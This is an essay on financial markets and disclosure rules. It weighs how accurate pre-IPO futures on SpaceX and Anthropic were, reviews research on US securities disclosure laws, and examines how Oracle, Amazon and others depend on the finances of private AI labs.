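The SpaceX future barely reacted to the accounts in the prospectus. *SPCX Pre-IPO Perpetual Momentum Lifts Off* (2026) reports a range of $196.75 to $216 from May 17 to May 25. The low came two days after the prospectus, and the price was back at $207.60 by May 25. On June 3 SpaceX filed a fixed offer price of $135, which press reports had anticipated. The future fell from just over $200 to $161 by June 5, according to Coinage's *The Biggest Winner in the SpaceX IPO Might Be Hyperliquid*. The offer price moved the future by about 20%, though it contained no news about the business.

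Traders had good reason to care about the offer price, since the futures contract's payout depended on where the shares first traded. But SpaceX had also published its losses, debts and AI spending, and none of this had a visible lasting effect on the contract's price. A trader who thought $200 was too high could have bet against it at almost no running cost, for a profit that Block Scholes calculates at close to 20%. The risk was that the price might rise before it fell. With five-fold leverage, a bet against the contract at $200 loses everything if the price touches $240.

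On the day of Anthropic's prospectus, the valuation implied by an Anthropic-linked future on Hyperliquid rose to $1.98 trillion, then fell to $1.87 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic-Linked Contracts Retreat From $1,980 After IPO Filing* (2026). Both valuations are within 5% of the late-August average. By November 10, when Anthropic published a price range of $70 to $78 a share, the future implied $98 a share, or about $1.7 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026).

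These are very few observations. SpaceX has two quotes, one of them from a digest that does not separate private-share prices from crypto prices. An older SpaceX contract had traded since November 2025, but with about 102 traders and $0.2 million of volume a day. Several of the sources also have a stake in these markets, including BitMEX, a crypto exchange. Open positions in Anthropic contracts were small even two days before the company listed, when trading was at its busiest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026) put them at 0.03% of the company's value.

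### Are the prices good enough?

Supporters say these markets work. Basar (2026), in *Pre-IPO Perpetuals Pass Anthropic Test*, describes the futures as a round-the-clock indication of demand, and the $1.7 trillion they implied just before the listing was within 3% of the first close. Ved, in *Hyperliquid*, found that in the hour before the chipmaker Cerebras first traded on Nasdaq, its future averaged only 1.3% above the price of that first trade. The markets also improved quickly. Arrakis Finance calculates that a $100,000 trade moved the Cerebras price by 4.7% when that contract launched in May, and the SpaceX price by 0.5% about two weeks later. SpaceX prices on different exchanges were at times 10% apart in early June, but within 1.2% of each other on the morning of the listing.

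How accurate these futures appear depends heavily on when their prices are measured. Before a new share starts trading, the stock exchange collects orders and publishes the price they imply, which futures traders can copy in the final minutes. Arrakis Finance therefore measured prices in the hour before the stock market opened and found the Cerebras future 18.5% too low. The futures exchanges agreed with one another about SpaceX, but their prices were all 15% to 18% above the first trade.

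A fairer test compares the futures with what an outsider could have predicted without them. The banks have already set the offer price by then, and newly listed shares often rise on the first day. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls a 20% rise classic, so a crude forecast is the offer price plus 20%.

| Company | Offer price | First trade | Error of the future | Error of the offer price plus 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
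| Cerebras | $185 | $350 | 18.5% too low | 37% too low |
| Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company | $60 | $68 | 37% too high | 6% too high |
| SpaceX | $135 | $150 | 18% too high | 8% too high |
| Anthropic | $83 | $111.50 | 12–15% too low | 11% too low |

The crude forecast was clearly better for Quantinuum and SpaceX, clearly worse for Cerebras and about as good for Anthropic. Four listings are too few to show which is better in general, and the futures reflected information about Cerebras that the banks' price did not. Arrakis Finance describes its own first three cases as "characterisation, not statistics".

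Neither method tests whether the first trade was at a good price, and the crude forecast needs an offer price, which OpenAI has not set. Traders in OpenAI futures are in the same position as those who priced SpaceX in mid-May or Anthropic in the summer, when quotes missed the eventual offer price by 8% to 50%.

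## What happened when US law changed how much companies had to disclose

Researchers can observe how a single company's price moved when it published accounts, but not how the price would have moved under a different law. Several times, Congress and the SEC have made one group of companies publish more, or let one group publish less, while the rules for similar companies stayed the same. Researchers can then subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that moved both groups equally, such as a rising stock market.

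The outcomes these researchers measured show different things. A rise in the average share price means that investors will pay more for the affected companies. The spread of returns, the reaction of prices to earnings news and the cost of trading a share are better measures of how much investors know.

### The dispute over the laws of 1933 and 1934

The Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration of new shares. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and made companies listed on national exchanges file audited accounts. In 1964 the economist George Stigler published the first serious empirical critique of this system, which tested the effect of the 1933 Act. He tracked the prices of large new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928 and from 1949 to 1955, comparing each with the market over five years. A share that rose from $20 to $30 while the market rose by 68.5% counted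 as having lost about 11%. Stigler concluded that registration had "no important effect" on the quality of new shares sold to the public.

Stigler's own numbers did not support this, according to the legal scholar Joel Seligman, a defender of mandatory disclosure. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in Stigler's data and found that the new issues of 1949–1955 had done better relative to the market than those of the 1920s in each of the five years after issue. Stigler's recalculation found the same for four of the five years, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Seligman adds that Stigler ignored dividends and did not match shares by how strongly they respond to the market.

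The spread of returns matters more for valuing an AI lab than the average return. After the SEC began its work, the returns on new issues varied less relative to the market. Stigler had written in 1961 that price dispersion is a measure of ignorance, but he suggested that returns varied less here merely because the SEC had kept risky companies out. Friend and Herman replied that better disclosure would itself reduce surprises, and that investors who could see the risks would be slower to buy risky issues. Stigler's study cannot settle the question because it compared two periods more than twenty years apart, with a depression and a world war in between, and had no comparison group of companies not subject to the law.

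Binz and Graham (2022) report in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* that later studies of the 1933 Act generally found the same pattern of lower volatility and unchanged average returns. Carol Simon's 1989 study was a partial exception. She found some effect on average returns among new companies whose shares traded outside the New York Stock Exchange, the group that investors probably knew least about.

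Disclosure could be useful even if average returns stayed the same. If buyers in the 1920s overpaid for some new companies and underpaid for others, the errors could have averaged out. Better information would then shrink the errors without changing the average.

George Benston's 1973 study of the 1934 Act compared two groups of companies on the New York Stock Exchange that already published accounts voluntarily. One group reported its sales and the other did not, so the Act required more new disclosure from the second group. Benston found no meaningful difference between the two groups' share prices that he could attribute to the Act, and he concluded that the required filings had not given investors anything of value.

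Binz and Graham ran a more precise test on Benston's two groups. They collected earnings dates by hand and looked only at the three days around each announcement. Most earlier researchers had looked at returns over months or years, when many other things move a share price. Those researchers had also ignored whether the newly published figures were good or bad, so a run of poor profits could have looked like a failure of the law.

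One of their measures is the profit of an imaginary investor who knows every earnings figure in advance, buys shares of companies about to report an increase and bets against those about to report a decrease. If earnings tell investors nothing new, this foresight is worthless. The other measure is how far a share price moves for a given surprise in earnings. Suppose reported earnings reveal $V$, the quantity investors want to know, plus an unrelated error $\varepsilon$. Investors who understand this move their estimate by only a fraction of the surprise:

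$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The fraction of apparent news that reaches the share price is one minus the noise share in Lambert and colleagues' cost-of-capital formula. If half the variance of the reported figure is noise, news that seems to be worth $2 a share moves the price by $1. If better rules cut the noise to a quarter of the variance, the same news moves the price by $1.50. A stronger reaction to earnings is therefore a sign of more trustworthy accounts.

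The value of foresight rose for the companies that had withheld sales and fell for the others. Price reactions to earnings also rose more for the first group, although the two groups had not differed significantly before the Act. The increase was immediate, but companies began publishing their sales only gradually after 1934, so the new sales figures were probably not the main cause. Auditing, common accounting rules and the threat of punishment are more likely causes. The increase was larger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively.

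Other recent work also suggests that the 1934 Act had some effect on information. *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, by Zhao, Li and Xu, reports that volatility fell significantly more among New York companies that had disclosed poorly before the Act than among those that had disclosed well. *Financial Reporting Effects of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act* reports that similar companies' accounts became more alike, and that earnings news from an industry's leading companies began to affect its other companies more. But several studies that Binz and Graham cite found no change in the market value or liquidity of the affected companies. Binz and Graham do not claim that the Act's benefits exceeded its costs, because they have no good data on the costs.

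### The extension of 1964: why a higher price is not a more accurate one

The 1934 reporting duties initially applied to companies listed on exchanges. In 1964 Congress extended them to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through a network of dealers. At first the extension covered companies with more than $1 million of assets and at least 750 shareholders. The holder-of-record test that private AI labs now take care not to meet comes from this law.

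Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, estimated how investors valued the change. In the weeks around the announcement that a company had begun to comply, the stocks of the most affected companies returned about 3.5% more than expected. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, they returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than expected, compared with listed companies of similar size and book value relative to price, whose disclosure duties did not change. Both results can be right, because investors had probably priced in much of the law's effect by the time a given company complied. The larger estimate covers a long period, though, so other events could have contributed to it.

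Even a 20% gain would not show that prices had become more accurate. Suppose outsiders can't tell two companies apart. If insiders took nothing, a share would be worth $80 in one and $120 in the other, but insiders at both quietly take $10 a share. The shares are therefore worth $70 and $110 to outside shareholders, and both trade at $90.

| | Price of the weaker company | Price of the stronger company | Average gain | Error in each price |
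|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | $90 | $90 | | $20 |
| Insiders stop taking money, but outsiders still can't tell the companies apart | $100 | $100 | 11% | $20 |
| Outsiders can tell the companies apart, but insiders still take money | $70 | $110 | none | $0 |

In the second row, the law makes shareholders richer but leaves every price as wrong as it was. In the third row, it corrects both prices but produces no average gain. An event study like that of Greenstone and colleagues would detect the change in the second row but not the one in the third.

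The researchers' interpretation is similar to the one in the second row. They think mandatory disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, but they could not determine how much of the gain came at the expense of the companies' insiders. Binz and Graham note another interpretation, from Christian Leuz and Peter Wysocki, that better disclosure lowered the companies' cost of capital. Either mechanism can raise a company's value without bringing estimates of that value closer together.

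### The over-the-counter rules of 1999 and 2021

The 1964 law did not cover many smaller over-the-counter companies. In 1999 the SEC approved a rule requiring companies quoted on the Bulletin Board, an electronic system where dealers posted prices, to file reports with the SEC or another regulator. A company that refused could still trade on the Pink Sheets, a rival system with no such requirement.

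In *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005), Bushee and Leuz found that over three quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the Bulletin Board after the rule change, more than 2,600 in all. Most were small, and audits and lawyers were expensive relative to their size. The companies that had already been filing gained, even though the rule required nothing new of them. Their share prices rose, and their liquidity (how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price) improved permanently. Bushee and Leuz take this as a sign that one company's disclosure can benefit others, for instance because a market has a better reputation when all its companies file.

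Leuz later returned to this market with Ulf Brüggemann, Aditya Kaul and Ingrid Werner, in a 2018 paper on more than 10,000 over-the-counter shares. As they explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017), the companies traded on the Bulletin Board, on the Pink Sheets or in the Grey Market, and only the Bulletin Board required registration with the SEC. Some companies on the other two filed anyway, because they had too many holders of record to stay exempt. Federal law overrides state rules for registered companies, while the rules for the others vary by state. Companies under stricter regimes had more liquid shares and a lower risk of sudden price crashes. However, companies had largely chosen their own regime, and those with nothing to hide can more easily accept strict rules, so part of the difference may come from the kind of company and not from the rules.

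The newest evidence comes from a change to the SEC's Rule 15c2-11, which governs when brokers may publish prices for over-the-counter shares. From September 28, 2021, brokers could publish prices only for companies that made current financial information public. Shares in companies that published nothing moved to an "Expert Market", whose quotes the public can't see. *When Disclosure Pays* (Bartlett and Honigsberg, 2025) covers more than 3,000 securities that lacked current disclosure when the SEC announced the final rule. Companies began to disclose for about 800 of them, and the rest lost their public quotes, a split similar to the one after the 1999 rule.

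Trading in the shares that lost their quotes dried up. The average number of market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell) fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the proportion of securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from about 90% to under 15%. Immediately after companies made their first disclosure, quoted spreads narrowed and more market makers took part. These companies' shares rose 19.5% more than the market in three days and 27.0% in six, according to Bartlett and Honigsberg's summary of the paper. The paper's abstract gives the same 19.5% gain for a narrower group, the companies that disclosed a bigger loss than in their last report.

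When a price rises on bad news, investors are probably responding to something other than the accounts. A company that disclosed also kept its public quote, and investors could not be sure in advance that a company would disclose. If they gave each company a one-in-four chance of disclosing and thought a share without a public quote would be worth 22% less, the price before the announcement would be 83.5% of the value with a quote. The announcement would then raise the price by about 20% even if the accounts contained no news. The study is strong evidence that investors value the combination of disclosure and a public market, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

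### Less disclosure under the JOBS Act of 2012

The JOBS Act is the most relevant of these changes to IPOs because it relaxed the rules for companies about to list. Companies with less than $1 billion of annual revenue could qualify as "emerging growth companies", a new category. They could then show investors two years of audited accounts instead of three, disclose less about executives' pay, postpone an outside audit of their internal controls and submit their draft prospectuses confidentially.

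#### Why less disclosure might raise underpricing

Researchers often use underpricing, the rise from the IPO price to the first day's close, as a sign of uncertainty. The standard explanation is that some buyers know more than others. Suppose new shares are equally likely to be worth $12 or $8, and informed investors buy half of every good issue and none of the bad ones, leaving the rest to uninformed investors. If banks charged the average value of $10, the uninformed investors would lose money and stop buying. They break even at $9.33, so the average share must rise by 7.1% on the first day. If fuller disclosure narrowed the possible values to $10.50 and $9.50, the required rise would be only 1.7%.

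Barth, Landsman and Taylor (2017), in *The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms*, compared 158 emerging growth companies that listed between June 2012 and December 2013 with 218 companies that listed between July 2009 and March 2012 and would have qualified for that status. Average underpricing was 20.8% for the emerging growth companies and 13.3% for the earlier group. After controls for size, age, industry, profitability, the lead bank and other characteristics, the gap was 7.1 percentage points on the first day and 12.9 points over 30 trading days. The first-day gap meant about $10 million in forgone proceeds for the average company, which raised about $140 million.

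Share prices were also more volatile in the later group. In the 30 trading days after the IPO, the standard deviation of daily returns was 0.27 points higher, an increase of roughly a tenth. The increase was in movements specific to each company, while sensitivity to the market did not change, as one would expect if investors had lost information about individual companies.

Barth and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the law was the cause:

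- Companies that used more of the Act's exemptions had more underpricing and more volatility, and the number of exemptions used accounted for the whole gap between the two groups.
- The effect was larger in research-intensive companies and in industries with few competitors, where companies have the most to lose by revealing their plans.
- Emerging growth companies published more forecasts and press releases after listing, and the extra uncertainty faded once they had announced earnings. It was still there after 60 days at the 22% that had not yet done so.

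Underpricing was generally linked more strongly to missing details of executive pay than to missing accounts, which suggests that some managers used the exemptions to hide generous pay. But the effect of each exemption is hard to separate from the others because companies often used several at once. For example, 96% of the companies that submitted a confidential draft also left out the discussion of executive pay.

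A 2017 study of 312 emerging growth companies by Susan Chaplinsky, Kathleen Weiss Hanley and Katie Moon reached a similar result using a different comparison. The smallest listed companies had been allowed to disclose less about their accounts and pay since 2008, so the Act changed less for them. The researchers found higher underpricing only among the larger companies that were newly eligible to do so. They found no savings in legal, accounting or underwriting fees, and estimated that the average company gave up about $21 million more.

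#### The case that the market did it

The years after April 2012 were part of a long bull market, and IPO returns tend to be high in good times. To account for this, *The Jobs Act Did Not Raise IPO Underpricing*, by Even-Tov, Patatoukas and Yoon, uses a comparison group of companies with more than $1 billion of revenue, which the Act did not cover. The sample runs from 2009 to 2015.

| | Average first-day return before the Act | After the Act | Change |
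|---|---|---|---|
| Companies eligible for the exemptions (202 before, 380 after) | 13.5% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Large companies, not eligible (39 before, 56 after) | 6.4% | 13.0% | 6.6 points |

The two changes differ by a tenth of a percentage point. If companies that the law did not affect had the same increase, the bull market can explain all of it.

However, the group of large companies is small, and first-day returns vary widely. If their standard deviation among large companies is 20 points, which is a moderate assumption, the 6.6-point change has a standard error of about 4 points. The comparison could then easily miss an effect of the size that Barth and colleagues estimated. They had also rejected large companies as their main comparison group, because only 28 had listed in their period after the Act, and most of those had more than 14 times the revenue of the average emerging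 growth company.

Even-Tov and colleagues also make an argument that does not rely on first-day returns. Offer prices rose relative to revenue, and by more at eligible companies than at large ones. They should have fallen if banks had begun to demand a bigger discount for uncertainty. The premium was concentrated in companies that presented only two years of accounts, which were nearly 1.4 times as likely as other emerging growth companies to lag the market over the next three years.

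The two teams disagree over what the first-day closing price means. Underpricing measures the cost of uncertainty only if the closing price is about right and the offer price is too low. If excited buyers push the closing price too high, the rise from the offer price reflects their enthusiasm. Even-Tov and colleagues lean towards the second view, but they do not blame the missing year of accounts for the high closing prices. The companies that left it out were smaller, spent more on research and had more often lost money, and such companies attract speculation anyway.

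The claim that the JOBS Act raised underpricing is therefore unproven. The evidence that it raised company-specific volatility is somewhat stronger, because Even-Tov and colleagues' criticism was about prices, but a hot market could also make newly listed shares more volatile. The link to the number of exemptions a company used doesn't settle whether the Act was the cause, because companies chose their exemptions and more speculative companies may have chosen more of them.

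The Act's exemptions also applied retroactively to companies that had listed between December 8, 2011 and the signing of the law on April 5, 2012, which let researchers test the law's effects without involving IPO pricing. Dharmapala and Khanna, in *The Costs and Benefits of Mandatory Securities Regulation*, found that these companies' share prices rose by a few percent as the market learned of the change. This is compatible with the 1964 result, in which shareholders gained from more disclosure, because the retroactive companies had already published full prospectuses and gained mainly relief from later costs such as the internal-controls audit. In neither case is the higher price evidence that investors had better information.

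### Opaque accounts and sudden crashes

Managers of companies that file accounts can often still hide bad results for a while, until there is too much to hide and the news comes out all at once. Stewart Myers and Li Jin modelled this in 2006, and their model predicts that shares of opaque companies crash more often than others. Between crashes, it predicts that their prices mostly follow the market, because little news about the company itself gets out.

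Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2008), in *Opaque Financial Reports, R-Square, and Crash Risk*, tested both predictions on individual companies. Their sample covers US companies from 1991 to 2005, according to Yamamoto's review of research on why share prices move together. They measured opacity by abnormal accruals. Accruals are the gap between reported profit and cash received, which arises, for example, when a company counts a sale before the customer pays. A statistical model predicts this gap from the company's sales growth and equipment, and the part the model doesn't predict is abnormal. Large abnormal accruals over three years, in either direction, suggest that managers have been adjusting profits.

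A crash in this research is a week in which a company's return, after removing market and industry movements, falls about 3.1 standard deviations or more below its average. If returns were normally distributed, a company would have roughly a 5% chance of such a week in a year. Opaque companies crashed more often than others, and market and industry movements accounted for a larger share of the variation in their returns (a higher R²). Both links seemed to disappear after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which tightened auditing and made chief executives certify their accounts. Hutton and colleagues suggest that managers manipulated profits less after the law, or could hide less information.

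A later re-test, *Opaque financial reports and R2* (2013), did not fully support the R² result. The result changed over time and did not hold up under a different statistical method and a measure of accruals that adjusts for a company's performance. That adjustment matters because fast-growing companies can have large accruals for legitimate reasons. R² is also ambiguous, since a share price may move independently of the market because it reflects more information or more noise. The crash result is more relevant here, and the over-the-counter comparison by Brüggemann and his co-authors is consistent with it.

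### From small companies to a trillion-dollar lab

Most of the evidence comes from companies that few people follow. Median annual revenue in the sample of Barth and colleagues was $76.5 million, which Anthropic earned about every ten hours in the third quarter of 2026. The over-the-counter companies were often even smaller. Research on a small company is seldom profitable, because correcting a 1% error in the price of a $10 million company is worth only $100,000 in total. The same error in a $1.5 trillion company is worth $15 billion, so investors, journalists and rivals research it more thoroughly. Disclosure adds less when others have already found much of what it contains.

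The press finds some facts more easily than others, though. Before Anthropic's prospectus, outsiders estimated its half-year revenue to within 4%, but their figure for second-quarter profit was only about a quarter of the true one. They lacked costs and contract terms, so the results on audited detail and enforcement from the 1934 Act probably carry over better than the results on companies that published nothing. Like AI labs, the New York Stock Exchange companies of the 1930s were large and closely watched. But the ones Binz and Graham studied had published accounts that left out sales, while AI labs have announced their sales without publishing accounts.

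The cost of compliance drove thousands of companies off the Bulletin Board, but it is trivial for a business that can raise $65 billion in one round. An AI lab does have strong reasons to keep information from competitors, and its investors would learn a lot from that information. The JOBS Act effect was largest among companies like this, which do a lot of research and operate in concentrated industries. If the bull market produced the effect, that pattern is weaker support, since bull markets also favour research-heavy companies.

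Taken at face value, the JOBS Act estimate of seven percentage points of extra underpricing implies that Anthropic would have lost about $6.6 billion on the $93.5 billion of shares it sold, or less than half of 1% of its value at the offer price. But Anthropic was far too large to qualify for any of the exemptions except the right to submit a draft prospectus confidentially, which any company now has. The exemptions let companies leave out only some of the disclosure in a prospectus, such as the oldest year of accounts, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effect of publishing no accounts at all.

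The gains in liquidity are harder to apply to AI labs. In June 2026, the gap between bids and asking prices for Anthropic's unlisted shares was about 9%, which would be wide even for many neglected shares. Nearly all of that gap should vanish when such a company lists, but Anthropic published its accounts and listed its shares within weeks of each other, so its listing can't show how much the accounts contributed. The same problem affects the companies that Bartlett and Honigsberg studied, because they could keep their public quotes only by disclosing. A lab that published full accounts while its shares remained private would let us separate the two effects, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done that.

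## Listed companies whose value depends on a private AI lab

A lab's unpublished accounts also matter to people who have never tried to buy its shares. A pension fund that tracks the US stock market owns part of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and some of their value depends on how much OpenAI and Anthropic will be able to pay them. These companies file full audited accounts, which can show that a lab has signed a contract but not whether it will have the money to pay for it.

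Contracts are the most direct link, because a listed supplier's future revenue may depend on a lab that doesn't publish its finances. A listed company that owns part of a lab also has to value that stake in its own accounts. Companies with no contract with a lab or stake in it are affected too, because investors who learn something about that lab revise their estimates of its rivals and their suppliers.

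### Oracle's order backlog

Oracle, a database company that now also rents out data centres, reports its remaining performance obligations, or backlog, which is contracted revenue it has yet to earn. On September 9, 2025, Oracle announced a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% in a year, after signing four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers. Its quarterly results had missed expectations, but its shares rose almost 36% the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle’s stock makes biggest single-day gain in 26 years* (2025). The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose about 0.3%.

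Oracle did not break its backlog down by customer. That Wednesday afternoon, after the shares had already risen sharply, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027, according to The Daily Upside. If the whole contract was in the backlog, it made up 66% of the total and 84% of the year's increase. OpenAI had committed to 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity earlier that summer, as the South China Morning Post noted, so investors knew it was a large customer, but they didn't know the price.

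Oracle had about 2.8 billion shares, so the jump added roughly $240 billion to its value. If Oracle kept a fifth of the contract's $300 billion in revenue as profit, it would earn $60 billion over the life of the deal, so most of the rise must have reflected hopes for contracts not yet signed.

The value of the signed part depends on whether OpenAI pays. Suppose the contract is worth $40 billion to Oracle today if OpenAI pays in full, and costs Oracle $60 billion if OpenAI fails after Oracle has borrowed and built. These figures are invented. If $p$ is the probability that OpenAI pays, the contract's expected value in billions of dollars is

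$$V = 40p - 60(1-p) = 100p - 60.$$

At a probability of 90%, the contract is worth $30 billion, and at 80% it is worth $20 billion. Below 60%, Oracle would be better off without it. An outsider whose confidence in OpenAI falls from 90% to 80% should therefore cut the contract's value by a third, even though nothing at Oracle has changed.

The backlog figure does not include this adjustment. US accounting rules let a company count a contract if it judges that it will probably collect the money, and accountants usually take "probable" to mean a chance of at least 75% to 80%. A contract with an 80% chance of payment therefore counts the same in the backlog as one with a 99% chance, though in the example the first would be worth $20 billion and the second $39 billion. Listed companies must also disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but this rule applies to revenue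 they have already earned. A contract that starts in 2027 could not trigger it in 2025, when Oracle was taking on the risk.

Oracle's shareholders could check how much it was borrowing and spending on construction, but not how much cash OpenAI had or the terms on which OpenAI could delay or cancel. PitchBook (2026) calculated in April that the contract required $60 billion a year from 2027, when OpenAI projected net revenue of about $53 billion. On those figures OpenAI could not have paid Oracle out of revenue even if it had no other costs, so Oracle was relying on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money. PitchBook put all of OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at over $1.15 trillion, 1.7 times the $665 billion of purchase commitments in the leaked statements for March 2026. Part of the difference may be orders in announced partnerships that OpenAI was not yet bound to make.

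### Oracle's shares after the jump

| Date | News | Oracle's shares |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | Backlog of $455 billion | up almost 36% |
| Early February 2026 | Oracle expresses confidence that OpenAI can pay | down |
| Spring 2026 | Report that OpenAI missed internal targets | down 7.7% |
| September 11, 2026 | Backlog up $26 billion in a quarter, to $664 billion | up 3% in early trading |
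| October 28, 2026 | Revenue target for fiscal 2030 | up 10.7% |
| November 20, 2026 | Oracle says it has all the funding it needs for the OpenAI contract | up as much as 3.3% after hours |

*Oracle said it was 'highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the attempt to reassure investors that preceded the February fall. Shareholders had no way to check whether Oracle's confidence was justified, and a supplier that publicly vouches for its customer draws attention to the possibility that the customer won't pay.

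In the spring, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. It had 900 million by February. CoreWeave, which also rents computing to OpenAI, fell 7.4%, and SoftBank fell almost 10%, according to The Next Web. Some of these falls may have been smaller by the close, and part of each came from a fall in the wider market. Still, a press report about user numbers, unsupported by financial accounts, cost Oracle's shareholders more than a tenth of what they had gained from the backlog announcement, unless the shares had fallen a great deal in between.

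By September 2026, Oracle's backlog was 46% larger than a year earlier. KSL's *Oracle rises as AI-fueled backlog growth deflects spending worries* reports an early share price gain of 3%, and *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026) reports a 7% gain for the same day. Both are far below the earlier 36% gain, but the backlog had also grown much less this time. By then, analysts were asking when Oracle's cash flow would recover.

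The October jump came from Oracle's revenue target of $225 billion for fiscal 2030. Oracle set the target on a day when the S&P 500 rose 0.28%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as Fed holds rates steady* (2026). If OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion in fiscal 2030, it will provide 27% of the target.

Oracle's November statement followed a $20 billion sale of debt and shares. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports that Oracle posted the statement a minute after the market closed and dismissed in advance any media report that contradicted it. "Fully funded" means that Oracle can afford to build the data centres. The statement does not cover whether OpenAI can afford to rent them, but Oracle's forecast depends on that. Oracle expects positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028, which runs from December 2027 to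 May 2028, after OpenAI's payments are due to begin. The statement may have been better received than the one in February because Oracle was describing its own finances, which it knows and must report.

### Anthropic in the profits of Amazon and Alphabet

Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments for the third quarter of 2025. At a 21% tax rate, the after-tax gain is $7.5 billion, or about 35% of Amazon's net income of $21.2 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported an unrealised gain of $8 billion for the first quarter of 2025 on its stake in an unnamed private company, which press reports identified as Anthropic. After tax at the same rate, the gain was about 18% of Alphabet's net income of $34.5 billion.

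Neither company sold anything to earn these sums. An investor with no significant influence over a private company may carry its shares at cost and revalue them when the company sells similar shares to someone else. If an investor owns 100 million shares bought at $10 and the company sells similar shares at $25, the investor books a $1.5 billion gain.

Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes. Under US rules, a rise in the value of such notes can stay out of profit until they convert into shares, when the accumulated gain enters profit all at once. Amazon's profit in a given quarter therefore depends partly on when the notes convert.

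*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from Anthropic than from its advertising business, one of the world's largest. That quarter was probably the second, which included the May round.

Outsiders learn almost nothing new about Anthropic from these gains, because they come from the price of a funding round that Anthropic had already announced. Microsoft's results were more useful for estimating OpenAI's losses, because Microsoft had to record a share of OpenAI's actual profit or loss. A gain can also repeat the error in a headline valuation, and outsiders can't see how well the investor has adjusted for the better terms of the newest shares.

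Valuing Amazon at a multiple of its profit can greatly overstate the effect of a one-off gain. At 30 times earnings, a $7.5 billion gain appears to add $225 billion to the company's value, but it adds at most $7.5 billion. Amazon identifies the gain in its results, so a careful reader can exclude it.

Since Anthropic listed its shares, its partners no longer need to estimate the value of their stakes, but their profits may become less steady. Holders of listed shares must generally value them at the market price at the end of each quarter. A holder of 500 million shares would have gained $23.6 billion between the late-November low and the December 3 close.

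Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing and resell its models. According to Rijo, Anthropic has promised to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon and Google would lose money on their Anthropic shares, cloud contracts and resale commissions at the same time.

### Profits that depend on someone else's spending

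A lab's finances also affect when companies across the industry report profits. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) distinguishes suppliers of chips and equipment, builders of data centres, and the labs that rent those data centres. When a builder buys chips, the supplier counts the sale as revenue at once, but the builder spreads the cost over several years.

Suppose a supplier spends $40 billion making chips and sells them to a builder for $100 billion. The supplier reports a $60 billion profit this year. The builder expects the chips to last five years, so it reports a cost of only $20 billion this year. Their combined profit this year is $40 billion, although no user of AI has paid anyone yet. Over the next four years, the builder reports the remaining $80 billion of costs. Without rent from a lab, the two companies would lose a combined $40 billion over the five years, so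 they need at least that much rent, net of running costs, to break even.

Damodaran thinks this effect has raised the total profits of US companies and supported share prices while interest rates rose. He estimates the current revenue of all AI products and services at about $250 billion, a figure that includes leaked run-rates and is small next to the sums invested. Suppliers' profits are real and audited, but whether they continue depends on the customers of the suppliers' customers, some of which don't publish their finances.

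Lenders are exposed as well. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected outside finance, mostly debt, to cover about half, and warned that closer ties between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. Its warning was mainly about debt and interdependence, which would remain even if every lab published its accounts. Missing disclosure adds to the problem because the borrower is often a data-centre company. The lender can demand that company's accounts, but may see much less of the finances of the lab whose rent is supposed to repay the loan.

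### How suppliers' shares moved when labs' figures came out

If labs' accounts contain important news for suppliers, the suppliers' shares should move when the accounts appear. Researchers measure this with an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the market's movement doesn't explain:

$$AR = R_{\text{share}} - \beta R_{\text{market}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly the share usually responds to the market. The simplest version sets it to 1 and subtracts the market's return.

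The effect of the June 2026 leak of OpenAI's audited accounts on these companies' value is hard to measure, because the figures spread from Zitron's newsletter to larger outlets over several days. The news was also mixed. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion had beaten an internal target of $10 billion, but its losses were enormous. Two days after the leak, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* that "it's hard to know what to think".

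The most relevant figure for a supplier was OpenAI's cash. Quartz reports that cash made up about half of OpenAI's assets at the end of 2025, or roughly $25 billion, which would cover less than six months of the payments it owes Oracle. But OpenAI had since closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital, so the figure was already out of date. Any movement in Oracle's or Microsoft's shares that week would be weak evidence about the leak.

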